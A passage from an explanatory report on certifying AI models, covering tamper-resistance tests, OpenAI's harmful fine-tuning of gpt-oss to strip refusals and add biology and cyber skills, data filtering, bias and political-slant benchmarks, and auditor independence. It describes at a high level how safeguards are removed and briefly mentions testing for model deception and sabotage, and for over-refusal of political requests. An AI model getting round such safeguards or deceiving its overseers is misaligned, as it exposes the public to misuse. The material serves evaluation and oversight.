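Most of the models in *TamperBench* were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In preliminary tests with fewer attacks, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. The software is free, and a certifier can run it on any Hugging Face model its hardware can handle.

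The harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness scores, with hardly any loss of ability. This result matters most to the hospital, because fine-tuning Heron on its own letters could unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, and the hospital would notice only by repeating the safeguard tests.

But every model in the study would fail if a certifier required refusals to survive tampering, so buyers couldn't use the certification to find out which model was the most dangerous. Models differ much more in what they can do once they have stopped refusing.

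### Training gpt-oss for harm

In the tests of gpt-oss-120b that METR reviewed, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could train an existing model further but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment it kept its general abilities. The team then trained it separately for biology and for cybersecurity. For biology, it learned to use a web browser and practised on specialist questions, including some about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, it practised hacking puzzles in an environment where it could run commands. The team left the professional-level puzzles out of the training and saved them for the final test.

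This is the third kind of test. Its results can differ a lot from those of the second, because specialised training can add skills a model didn't have, whereas removing refusals reveals what it already knows.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of o3, its closed model, that didn't refuse requests. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The two were about equal on average across four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

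The modified gpt-oss generally scored highest among open-weight models on biology, though it often led only slightly or tied. On SecureBio's tests, it was three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public.

OpenAI didn't give the rival models the same harmful training, and says it therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst. This makes gpt-oss look like a larger step beyond them than it was, so the bias works against OpenAI's conclusion. But OpenAI also chose the tests, did the training and wanted to release the model. An independent laboratory with a million dollars to spend could now repeat the study on the public weights.

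Such a study also creates a dangerous model. OpenAI published only a general description of its method and kept the modified weights private. A certifier would have to protect such weights at least as carefully as a closed developer protects its best model, which many small laboratories couldn't do.

### Inkling and its outside testers

Thinking Machines followed part of OpenAI's approach in 2026 with Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help with these tasks compared with other open-weight models. As Thinking Machines describes it, the fine-tuning removed the refusals but didn't train the models in a dangerous skill, so the test reveals less than OpenAI's study about what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

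The company did more than OpenAI to involve outsiders in the testing itself, giving four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tested dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity, while Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage by the model. Depending on what they tested, the organisations found either no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed, or no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had.

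This is better evidence than a developer's word alone, and few developers arrange anything similar. But Thinking Machines summarised the results without giving scores, so a reader can't tell whether Inkling was far below the strongest open model or almost level with it. The company also did the harmful fine-tuning itself.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total harm a model could enable. To limit it, a certifier sets a fixed threshold, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines relied mainly on marginal risk, though it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

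The argument for the marginal standard is that if criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding Heron doesn't stop them and deprives hospitals of a useful tool. The problem with this standard is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose the most dangerous public model scores 100 on an index of harmful capability, and a certifier approves any new model that scores at most three points above the highest-scoring public model. If each new model uses the full allowance, the tenth scores 130, even though every developer can truthfully report a marginal increase of three points. If the certifier also set a fixed limit of 115, it would approve the first five models and reject the sixth.

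The baseline can't easily fall, because nobody can recall the earlier weights. Wallace and colleagues emphasized marginal risk more than OpenAI had in previous releases because a developer can do so little after releasing weights. This helps explain why they compared gpt-oss with models already in circulation, but repeated small increases in risk are also more dangerous when releases are permanent.

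Real releases can also raise the baseline in large jumps. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to build exploits, and gave it first to trusted defenders. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues were describing similarly strong abilities in GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download. A post on the web-hosting company Donweb's blog, *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One careless release can thus lower the standard for every other developer. The developer of another open model at that level could now report almost no marginal risk, although Anthropic had thought the same level too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

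In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models have therefore been improving faster at these skills than the closed frontier.

A marginal comparison also depends on the choice of rivals and the precision of the tests. If the true level rises by three points per release and the standard error is also three points, a developer may honestly find no significant difference each time. A certifier could reduce this drift by comparing every model with a fixed set of reference models from a stated date as well as with the current best. It should also set an absolute limit for the worst harms. This limit can change as defences improve. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today may become less risky to release as people prepare to cope with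 it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, which helps explain why attackers can recover it so easily. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from acquiring that knowledge by removing documents on certain subjects from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data and trained language models from scratch. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on that subject. The protection held through 10,000 fine-tuning steps, while refusal-based defences have survived several hundred in outside tests. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

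However, the protection failed when someone supplied the missing information in the prompt, because the models could still read and reason about it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can paste in documents or connect the model to a search engine, so filtering mainly helps against people who don't have the right documents or don't know what to look for.

The 10,000-step result also comes from the defence's own developers, and *TamperBench* examined only defences based on refusal. Hossain and colleagues say their software could also test filtered models, which would be a sensible next step. A certifier should test a filtered model three times: as released, after fine-tuning, and with relevant documents in the prompt.

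Partial filtering may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text it used from several biology-related datasets. When Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model trained without this reduction, they found no substantial effect on biology scores. Half of a large body of text probably still contains most of its facts. A developer's statement that it "filtered" the data is therefore weak evidence, unless someone has tested how well the model still answers questions on the filtered topics.

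Filtering probably suits some subjects better than others. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings and procedures, which a model learns from specific documents and might not work out for itself. The company calls this a hypothesis and warns that a capable model might infer the missing facts. Cyber skills look harder to remove, because a model that is good at finding software faults for a programmer can do much the same for an attacker.

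### Whether removable safeguards are worth testing

Critics of compulsory review argue that testing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them, and *TamperBench* strengthens their case, since it found no model that resisted tampering. Certifying a model for its refusals might even do harm, by reassuring the public about a dangerous model or by encouraging developers to make models that refuse honest requests.

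The critics are right about attackers with some skill, but most users never alter the model. A person in crisis who talks to an app that runs Heron will not fine-tune it first, so a test of how Heron responds to talk of suicide measures real protection for that person, as long as the app's operator keeps the tested files and settings. The same is true of children who use a homework tool. A certifier can therefore test refusals that protect users or prevent casual misuse without claiming that those refusals stop skilled attackers.

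Operators can also restore some protection. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital could run such a filter around Heron and ask a certifier to test the two together. The filter would protect the hospital's service but not anyone else's copy of Heron.

Safeguards may also deter people who would give up at the first obstacle. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Stephen Casper argues that developers have methods that can meaningfully reduce the risks from open-weight models. His claim seems plausible for data filtering, where an attacker has to find the missing knowledge, but less so for refusals when people can easily download an uncensored copy of the same model.

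A certifier can still measure capability where refusals don't last. If Heron can't do something dangerous after a serious attempt to train it for harm, it matters much less whether anyone can remove its refusals. UK AISI and CAISI took a step in this direction in July 2026 by testing how well Kimi K3 could build exploits. K3 didn't achieve the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks, which suggests that alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

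Zero successes in 41 tasks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. K3 also completed one attack on a simulated company network, so failing a single benchmark didn't make it harmless. The institutes tested K3 before its weights were released, when nobody had trained it further, so their result was another lower bound, though a more informative one than a refusal rate.

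So far, there is little evidence of actual harm. The post on Donweb's blog quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But attackers rarely reveal which model they used, and with open weights no provider can see the requests. A month is also a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to trace it.

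A capability result also gets out of date, even if the weights never change, because someone may find a better way to train the model or write better software for running it as an agent. A certifier can report that Heron failed at a list of tasks in December 2026, with its refusals removed and after a stated amount of money and expert time had been spent on harmful training. That result doesn't guarantee that Heron will never be able to build a working exploit, but the certifier can repeat the test when training methods or agent software improve.

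## Testing ethical performance

People who call a model ethical may mean that it treats patients alike whatever their sex or religion, that it answers political questions fairly, that its developer had the right to use the training data, or that the developer has been open about how it made the model. Some of these are easier to agree on than others. People who disagree about copyright can still agree on whether a publisher signed a licence. But no measurement can settle what counts as a fair answer about Taiwan, because people disagree about the standard to measure against.

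CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 tests none of these things, so a hospital that wanted to know about them would have to find other evidence or run its own tests.

### Unequal treatment of groups

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), it is often the only bias benchmark that developers report when they release a commercial model. BBQ has 58,492 questions about nine characteristics, such as race and physical appearance, and two combinations of characteristics.

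In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must identify who is strong by choosing John, Maria or "not answerable". The text gives no reason to pick either person, so "not answerable" is correct. Each question also has a version that supplies the missing fact. If the text added that Maria lifts twice as much as John, the correct answer would be Maria, and a model that still chose John would be following the stereotype instead of the text.

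For the ambiguous questions, *PakBBQ* (2025) gives the bias score as

s = (1 − *a*) × (2*b*/*n* − 1).

Here *a* is the share of questions that the model correctly called unanswerable, *n* is the number of times it named someone anyway, and *b* is the number of those answers that fit the stereotype. A positive score means a lean towards stereotypes, a negative score a lean against them, and zero no lean. When the question supplies the missing fact, the formula omits the factor (1 − *a*).

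Suppose Heron calls 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions unanswerable, and 70 of its other 100 answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. A rival calls only 500 unanswerable, and 270 of its other 500 answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.5 × 0.08, which is also 0.04. The rival guesses five times as often, but Heron's guesses lean much more toward the stereotype. A certifier should publish both parts of the score, because which fault is worse depends on the use.

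Developers more often report BBQ accuracy, which is even harder to interpret because a model may answer wrongly either from bias or from poor reasoning. When Desai and colleagues ranked models by BBQ accuracy, the ranking was closer to rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to rankings from other bias benchmarks. A model whose score improves may therefore be reasoning better while remaining just as biased.

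A model can also avoid bias by declining to answer. If Heron said "not answerable" every time, it would score perfectly on the ambiguous questions and be useless on the rest. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of small open models, calls this kind of problem "vacuous neutrality" and reports a measure of usefulness alongside the bias scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found a similar trade-off in reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Those that avoided stereotypes more strongly were sometimes less faithful to the context. Some also avoided certain stereotypes while reinforcing others, which an average score can hide.

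BBQ also covers less than its size suggests. *BBQ* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, warns that the scores rest on only 25 templates in each category and apply only to US English-speaking culture. Researchers have since written versions for Pakistan, India and the Philippines. The Indian one, *BharatBBQ* (2025), separates stereotyping from a preference for one answer by asking questions in opposite forms, such as who is strong and who is weak. A model that answers "John" to the first and "Maria" to the second is stereotyping, but one that answers "John" to both may just favour that answer.

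The hospital can test directly for unequal treatment by taking 400 old letters, making a second version of each with only the patient's sex changed, and having Heron summarise both. Suppose Heron omits an important symptom from only the woman's version in 24 pairs and from only the man's in eight. If sex made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Doctors would have to choose letters in which the patient's sex has no medical relevance, but after that the result is a matter of fact.

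A bias test should match how the model will be used. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested models for bias both when they considered groups separately and when they had to compare groups. Asking a model to reason step by step had little effect on bias in the separate tests but increased it in the comparisons. Separate tests suit the hospital because Heron summarises one patient at a time, but an employer who asks a model to choose between two applicants needs comparison tests.

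### What ethics benchmarks measure

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai and colleagues checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings, and compared the rankings from the rest.

Bias benchmarks often ranked models differently. A model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark was a better guide to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on another. A similar format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI model, was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than a similar subject.

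Scores on ethics benchmarks largely tracked general capability. When an ethics benchmark was paired with a capability benchmark, a single underlying ability explained the models' answers to both almost as well as two separate abilities did. This is probably because many ethics questions have an expected answer, which more capable models are better at finding. A model that finds the expected answer may not act on it.

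One fairness test, DecodingTrust-Fair, seems to penalise accurate predictions. A model predicts from a person's sex, race, education and other details whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and its score is the gap between groups. If it predicts a high income for 30% of the men and 10% of the women, the gap is 20 percentage points. A smaller gap counts as fairer, but incomes do differ between groups, so a model whose predictions reflect this may score worse. A bank's customers might want equal results from a model that helps with loans, while an economist would want accurate predictions. An evaluator has to decide between these aims when choosing the score.

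Evidence on models acting as agents is just as mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. In one of them, R-Judge, models read records of agents' actions and judge whether they are safe. Models' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on safe and unsafe records, correlated strongly with their scores on a general knowledge test (0.71), but their success rate on safe records alone did not (0.16). Small samples were also misleading. Across seven models, results on two of the benchmarks appeared negatively correlated (−0.64), but across 18 there was almost no correlation (0.02).

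Because these benchmarks disagree, a certifier cannot use one of them to measure bias in general. They may still be sound, since "bias" covers many behaviours that need not occur together, and Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing subjects.

Little direct evidence shows that any of these scores predict how a model behaves in use. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that older template-based tests don't resemble real conversations with chatbots and make it hard to tell whether a model knows about a bias or acts on it. A test using 400 altered letters is therefore better evidence for the hospital than BBQ's 58,492 questions.

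### CAISI's test for Chinese state narratives

In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI also tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones for what it called Chinese Communist Party narratives. The test had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI asked the questions in English and Chinese.

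NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which describes a later and larger version of the test, defines the score as the average percentage of the Party's talking points that a model's answers align with. An answer that repeated one of four talking points would score 25%. TechRepublic reported that DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American ones. V3.1's rate in English was only roughly double the American rate, so the headline figure describes its Chinese answers better.

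Language mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested two months later. It scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little alignment in Spanish and Arabic. The questions had changed, so these figures can't be compared with V3.1's. CAISI's 2026 reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't include this test, so they don't show whether newer Chinese models are more or less slanted.

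The result depends on the list of talking points and on who judged them false. NIST says CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but the announcement doesn't name who wrote this list. The American models answered the same questions about China, but the announcement includes no matching test of whether any model repeats misleading claims by the US government. Such a test would have been awkward for a government agency, but without it the study can't show that DeepSeek repeats Beijing's misleading claims more often than GPT-5 repeats Washington's.

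Hartford, who develops open models, objects that a model trained on Chinese data and subject to Chinese censorship law will naturally reflect Chinese views, and that this is not a security vulnerability. That is a fair point about security, but a false answer about Tiananmen Square still misleads the user.

Researchers outside the US government have found slant in DeepSeek too. An Estonian report described by CEPA, a policy institute, found that DeepSeek inserted official Chinese positions into answers about the war in Ukraine. When asked about the atrocities in Bucha, it added, unprompted, that China had consistently supported peace. China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions asked in Chinese, while the original R1, which was built from V3, did so for 30%.

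*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, which seems to contradict CAISI. This may be because the chatbots have filters around the model, whereas CAISI ran the weights alone. A hospital that downloads a Chinese model shouldn't assume that tests of the developer's app apply to the downloaded model, or vice versa.

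### Comparable tests of American and European models

The closest equivalent for American models is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten jurisdictions. Five of these, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five, including Britain, Japan and the United States, do not. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about permissive ones.

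Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Two other American models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of these requests.

The Board counted refusals as failures because it used international human rights law as its standard, which strongly protects political criticism. CAISI counted responses that agreed with the Chinese government. A model that refused to discuss China at all would repeat no talking points, so it could do very well on CAISI's test and badly on the Board's. The Board's study was limited to English prompts sent from Australia, and it cannot establish whether the refusals came from training data, deliberate restrictions or something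 else.

Developers also choose standards. Osmonbekov mentions that Anthropic reported a score of 94% on its own test of political even-handedness. In the Board's study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers against Trump and refused all five against Xi. Both results can be correct, because a model may be even-handed on one set of political questions but not on another.

Models from several countries seem more likely to refuse questions about politicians from their own country. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese figures, and Russian models refused most often when asked about figures born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Two Russian models refused especially often in Russian, while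 Mistral, from France, refused most often in Arabic. Some of the apparent refusals occurred only because the model lacked information about the person.

An evaluator's choice of comparison models can determine what counts as censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) calls a refusal "local" censorship if R1 declines a topic and reference models such as o1, Gemini and Llama do not. If the reference models also decline, it calls the refusal "global" censorship, which it partly attributes to legal standards that most countries accept. This is a practical way to identify refusals peculiar to R1, but it takes the behavior of mostly American models as the norm.

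The choice of judge can also bias the result. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade answers from R1 and another OpenAI model for propaganda, with human checks on some answers. A certifier could use several judges from different countries and publish the cases where they disagree.

A fairer design keeps the request the same and changes only its target. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten American, Chinese and open-weight models this way and found that responses varied with the political target, even among open-weight models. Some models also switched from refusing to deflecting when the language was Chinese, so counting only refusals would have missed part of the effect. According to the study, comparing models by country can't show that regulation caused the difference, because the models' training data and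 methods also differ.

### Consent to the use of training data

Whether a developer had permission to use its data is mostly a question of documents. Fairly Trained requires all the training data to fall into one of four categories:

- material that a rights holder supplied for training under a contract;
- material under an open licence that suits the use;
- material in the public domain everywhere in the world;
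- material that the developer fully owns.

Suppose Heron's developer trained it on licensed textbooks, openly licensed articles, its own staff's notes and some old medical books. If one of the old books is out of copyright in Canada but still protected in France, that book fails the public-domain rule.

Certification by Fairly Trained involves more than checking facts, because its categories reflect a view about consent. Fairly Trained accepts a licence from a record label or picture library as consent, even if the musician or photographer never specifically agreed to AI training. Someone who thinks each creator should decide would want a stricter rule. A developer who relies on a legal exception to copyright might call the rule too strict, since training can be lawful without anyone's consent. The hospital also couldn't learn from the certificate whether the data included private medical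 details.

### Grading openness

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld treat openness as a matter of degree. They collect evidence on each of the 15 features in their index, then combine the results to rank models. They compare this to a press freedom index, which also combines several measurements.

Their August 2026 list placed OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, near the top. GLM-5 was in the bottom third, below gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1. They say very little of Llama is open apart from its weights, which they call "the most inscrutable component".

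People can check most of this evidence whatever their politics, but combining 15 features into one rank requires deciding how much each one matters. A hospital worried about bias might care most about the training data and very little about how easy the software is to install, so it should look at the separate features before the rank.

### What open weights show, and what they hide

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues show how much more researchers can learn from open materials. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

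Researchers trained the open-weight Llama 2 13B further on state media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This is good evidence that state media can shift a model's answers, because the two models differed only in the extra training.

With closed models, the team could only compare outputs. Nine people compared answers without knowing which were originally in Chinese. In 75% of comparisons, they judged the Chinese one to be more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. This fits the same explanation, but differences between the two languages' training data could have other causes. In a wider test of 37 countries, models gave answers more favourable to a government when responding in its country's main language, if that country had a less free press.

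Open weights let an evaluator see how extra training changes a model's political answers, but not where an existing slant came from. Waight and colleagues showed that extra training on state media could slant Llama's answers. A similar slant in GLM-5.2 might come from its original data, from later training by staff who wanted certain answers, or from text written by another model. Without the training data, an evaluator also can't confirm that the developer had permission to use it or see which groups it underrepresents.

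### Certifying when people disagree

A certifier could apply a single ethical standard and pass or fail each model. Buyers would find this easy to use, but someone has to choose the standard. If the limit on CAISI's test were 6%, V3.1 would pass in English and fail in Chinese. A Chinese certifier would probably reject the test itself. China's rules for public services already apply a single standard that includes political acceptability. Human rights law has broader international support than either government's view, but governments that punish criticism are unlikely to accept it as the basis for a certificate.

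The certifier could instead publish a profile of results without a verdict. For Heron, the profile might show how often the model omitted men's and women's symptoms, and its refusal rate for political requests by country and language, along with the questions and scoring rules. Buyers in Riga and Riyadh could use the same profile and reach different decisions. A profile takes more effort to read than a verdict, and a developer may advertise only the favourable results. The certifier must still decide what to measure, and a profile that covered Tiananmen Square but left out Guantánamo Bay would be slanted even if all its figures were correct.

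The least controversial option is to certify only process and disclosure, for example by checking whether the developer kept records of its data and published its bias tests. But a model with a serious bias could still be certified if the developer documented it. Checking can also take a long time. In *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant expected weeks of work for each system and said that volunteers couldn't do it. Others suggested that developers certify themselves, with an arbitrator for disputed cases. That would take much less work, but it would catch false claims only when someone complained.

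A sensible scheme would probably use different methods for different questions. It could set a pass mark for unequal treatment in a specified use, because few people would defend a model that leaves out more of women's symptoms than of men's. It could also give a verdict on data licences once it had defined consent. For political questions, it should publish a profile of the model's answers and name the people who wrote the reference answers.

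## Setting the pass mark and keeping the evaluator independent

Once the laboratory has tested Heron, a certifier has to turn the results into a decision. It can pass or fail Heron, grade it, or publish a profile of separate results.

A pass/fail verdict is the easiest result to write into a contract, but it doesn't show a buyer whether a model passed easily or barely. If at most 6% of hidden-instruction attacks may succeed, models with rates of 0.1% and 5.9% get the same certificate, while one with 6.1% gets none. Grades preserve more detail, but they create several such cut-offs. If the certifier grades models against a reference group, as AILuminate mostly does, the grades also change meaning whenever the group changes. A profile keeps the detail, but each hospital has to decide what rate it can tolerate. The certifier can avoid some of these problems by publishing the full profile along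 with a verdict for one stated use.

### Allowing for chance

In the laboratory's test, 30 of 600 attacks (5%) on Heron succeeded. If the limit is 6%, whether Heron passes depends on how the certifier allows for chance.

If the certifier requires only a measured rate of at most 6%, which allows 36 successes, Heron passes. However, a model with a true rate of 7% would also pass about 19% of the time. If the certifier instead requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below 6%, which allows only 26 successes, Heron fails. A model with a true rate of 5% would also fail about three times in four, even though it meets the standard.

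The second rule makes sense when a wrong pass could do serious harm. It also gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests, because with 6,000 attempts the model with a true rate of 5% would pass about 96% of the time.

The certifier should commit to a pass mark before it sees any results, preferably one that someone else has set. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. It recommends that lawmakers and standards bodies set the requirements, that evaluators report what they find, and that regulators, courts and buyers decide what to do about the findings. A certifier that passes or fails models makes part of that decision for buyers, so it should at least not choose its own pass mark.

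### Why a weighted total can hide poor security

Some schemes add up scores for different properties. If *C* is a model's capability score, *S* is its security score and *w* is the weight on capability, the total is

T = *w* × C + (1 − *w*) × S.

Suppose capability counts for 70% of the score, security counts for 30%, and the pass mark is 75. Heron scores 95 for capability and 40 for security, which gives it 78.5 overall. A rival scores 75 and 80, which gives it 76.5. Both pass, and Heron ranks higher even though a stranger could hijack it much more easily, because each extra point of capability makes up for about 2.3 points of security.

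The hospital can't make that exchange, because better summaries don't protect patients whose records have been stolen. A more capable model may do more damage if hijacked, because it can carry out harder instructions. Changing how much each score counts doesn't solve the problem. If the scores counted equally, Heron would fail, but a model scoring 100 for capability and 50 for security would pass.

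A certifier can prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each important property. But each minimum adds another chance of failing a good model by mistake. A good model with an independent 5% chance of failing each of five minimums will fail at least one 23% of the time. The certifier should therefore reserve minimums for faults that would do real harm.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the laboratory gives Heron 300 randomly chosen letters and Heron makes no serious mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That is about 5% for *p* = 1%, and less for higher rates, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A single failure would raise the bound to 1.6%, and the laboratory would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower it to 0.1%.

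This bound is useful to a hospital that receives similar letters, but it is little help against an attacker, who can choose the letter's wording. Suppose one wording in a million makes Heron leak a patient's records. A test with 300 random wordings would find one only 0.03% of the time. An attacker who tried 10,000 wordings an hour on a downloaded copy would need about 100 hours on average, and could then send the successful wording to every hospital that uses Heron.

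For deliberate attacks, a pass mark should therefore specify how thoroughly testers must search for an attack, as well as the result required. For example, the certifier could require that two specialists with full access to the weights fail to find a working attack in 200 hours. A pass wouldn't bound the success rate of a better or more patient attacker, but the hospital would know how much effort had failed.

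### How much a pass should raise confidence

The value of a pass depends on how many bad models also pass. Suppose 60 of 100 models meet a standard, and the test passes 90% of those. The table compares a test that passes 20% of the other 40 with one that passes 60% of them because developers have learned to game it.

| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Good models that pass | 54 | 54 |
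| Bad models that pass | 8 | 24 |
| All models that pass | 62 | 78 |
| Chance that a model that passed is good | 87% | 69% |

Before the test, a buyer who picks one of these models at random has a 60% chance of getting a good one. Choosing a model that passed raises that chance to 87%, but only to 69% once developers game the test. Gaming also raises the number of passes from 62 to 78, so the industry seems to be improving when developers have only become better at passing.

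A certifier can't see the 20% or the 60% in its own results, so it has to estimate them, either by testing models it knows to be bad or by having someone else recheck a sample of passes.

### Who chooses and pays

A lenient evaluator has the same effect as a gamed test, and developers who choose and pay their own evaluators have a reason to look for one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

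A developer can get a bad model certified by shopping around, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three certifiers each pass 90% of good models and 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. A developer who tries all three and publishes only a pass can get a bad model certified 49% of the time. If every developer did this, a pass would raise a user's confidence that a model is good from 60% to only about 75%. A certification scheme can prevent this by registering every evaluation before it starts and publishing all the outcomes.

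Price competition makes matters worse, because an evaluator who skips half the work can charge less. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still fear losing future work or access after a critical report. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models also risk legal threats. When the weights are public, evaluators don't have to worry about losing access unless they hope to test the developer's next model before its release.

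Evaluators who sell other services have a further conflict of interest. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law restricts what financial auditors can sell. Developers would then have to pay a second firm to learn the system before that firm could fix anything.

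Desai also notes that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments but does not define independence or specify who is qualified to carry them out. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments, and some of Kalkar's team work for evaluation organisations, so both have something to gain from stricter rules. The gap still matters because the six companies are supposed to hire their auditors by 31 December.

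Government evaluators don't need the developer's money, but they have interests of their own. In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US centre, CAISSI, to the White House. It also said that six months earlier the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, which would have been before the centre assessed GLM-5.2. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House connection had raised concerns about independence, and ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent leader.

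None of this shows that anyone changed a result. But it gives Z.ai less reason to accept an unfavourable result, and American companies may wonder whether a political dispute could affect their own results. The British institute reached similar findings on GLM-5.2's cyber skills, which is some reassurance, though Britain is an American ally and the two institutes share testing software. A similar result from a country with different interests would be stronger evidence.

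### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The safeguards looked good on paper. The regulator certified the auditors, limited them to three years in a row at one plant, and could decertify any who filed false reports.

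Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the average cost of an audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
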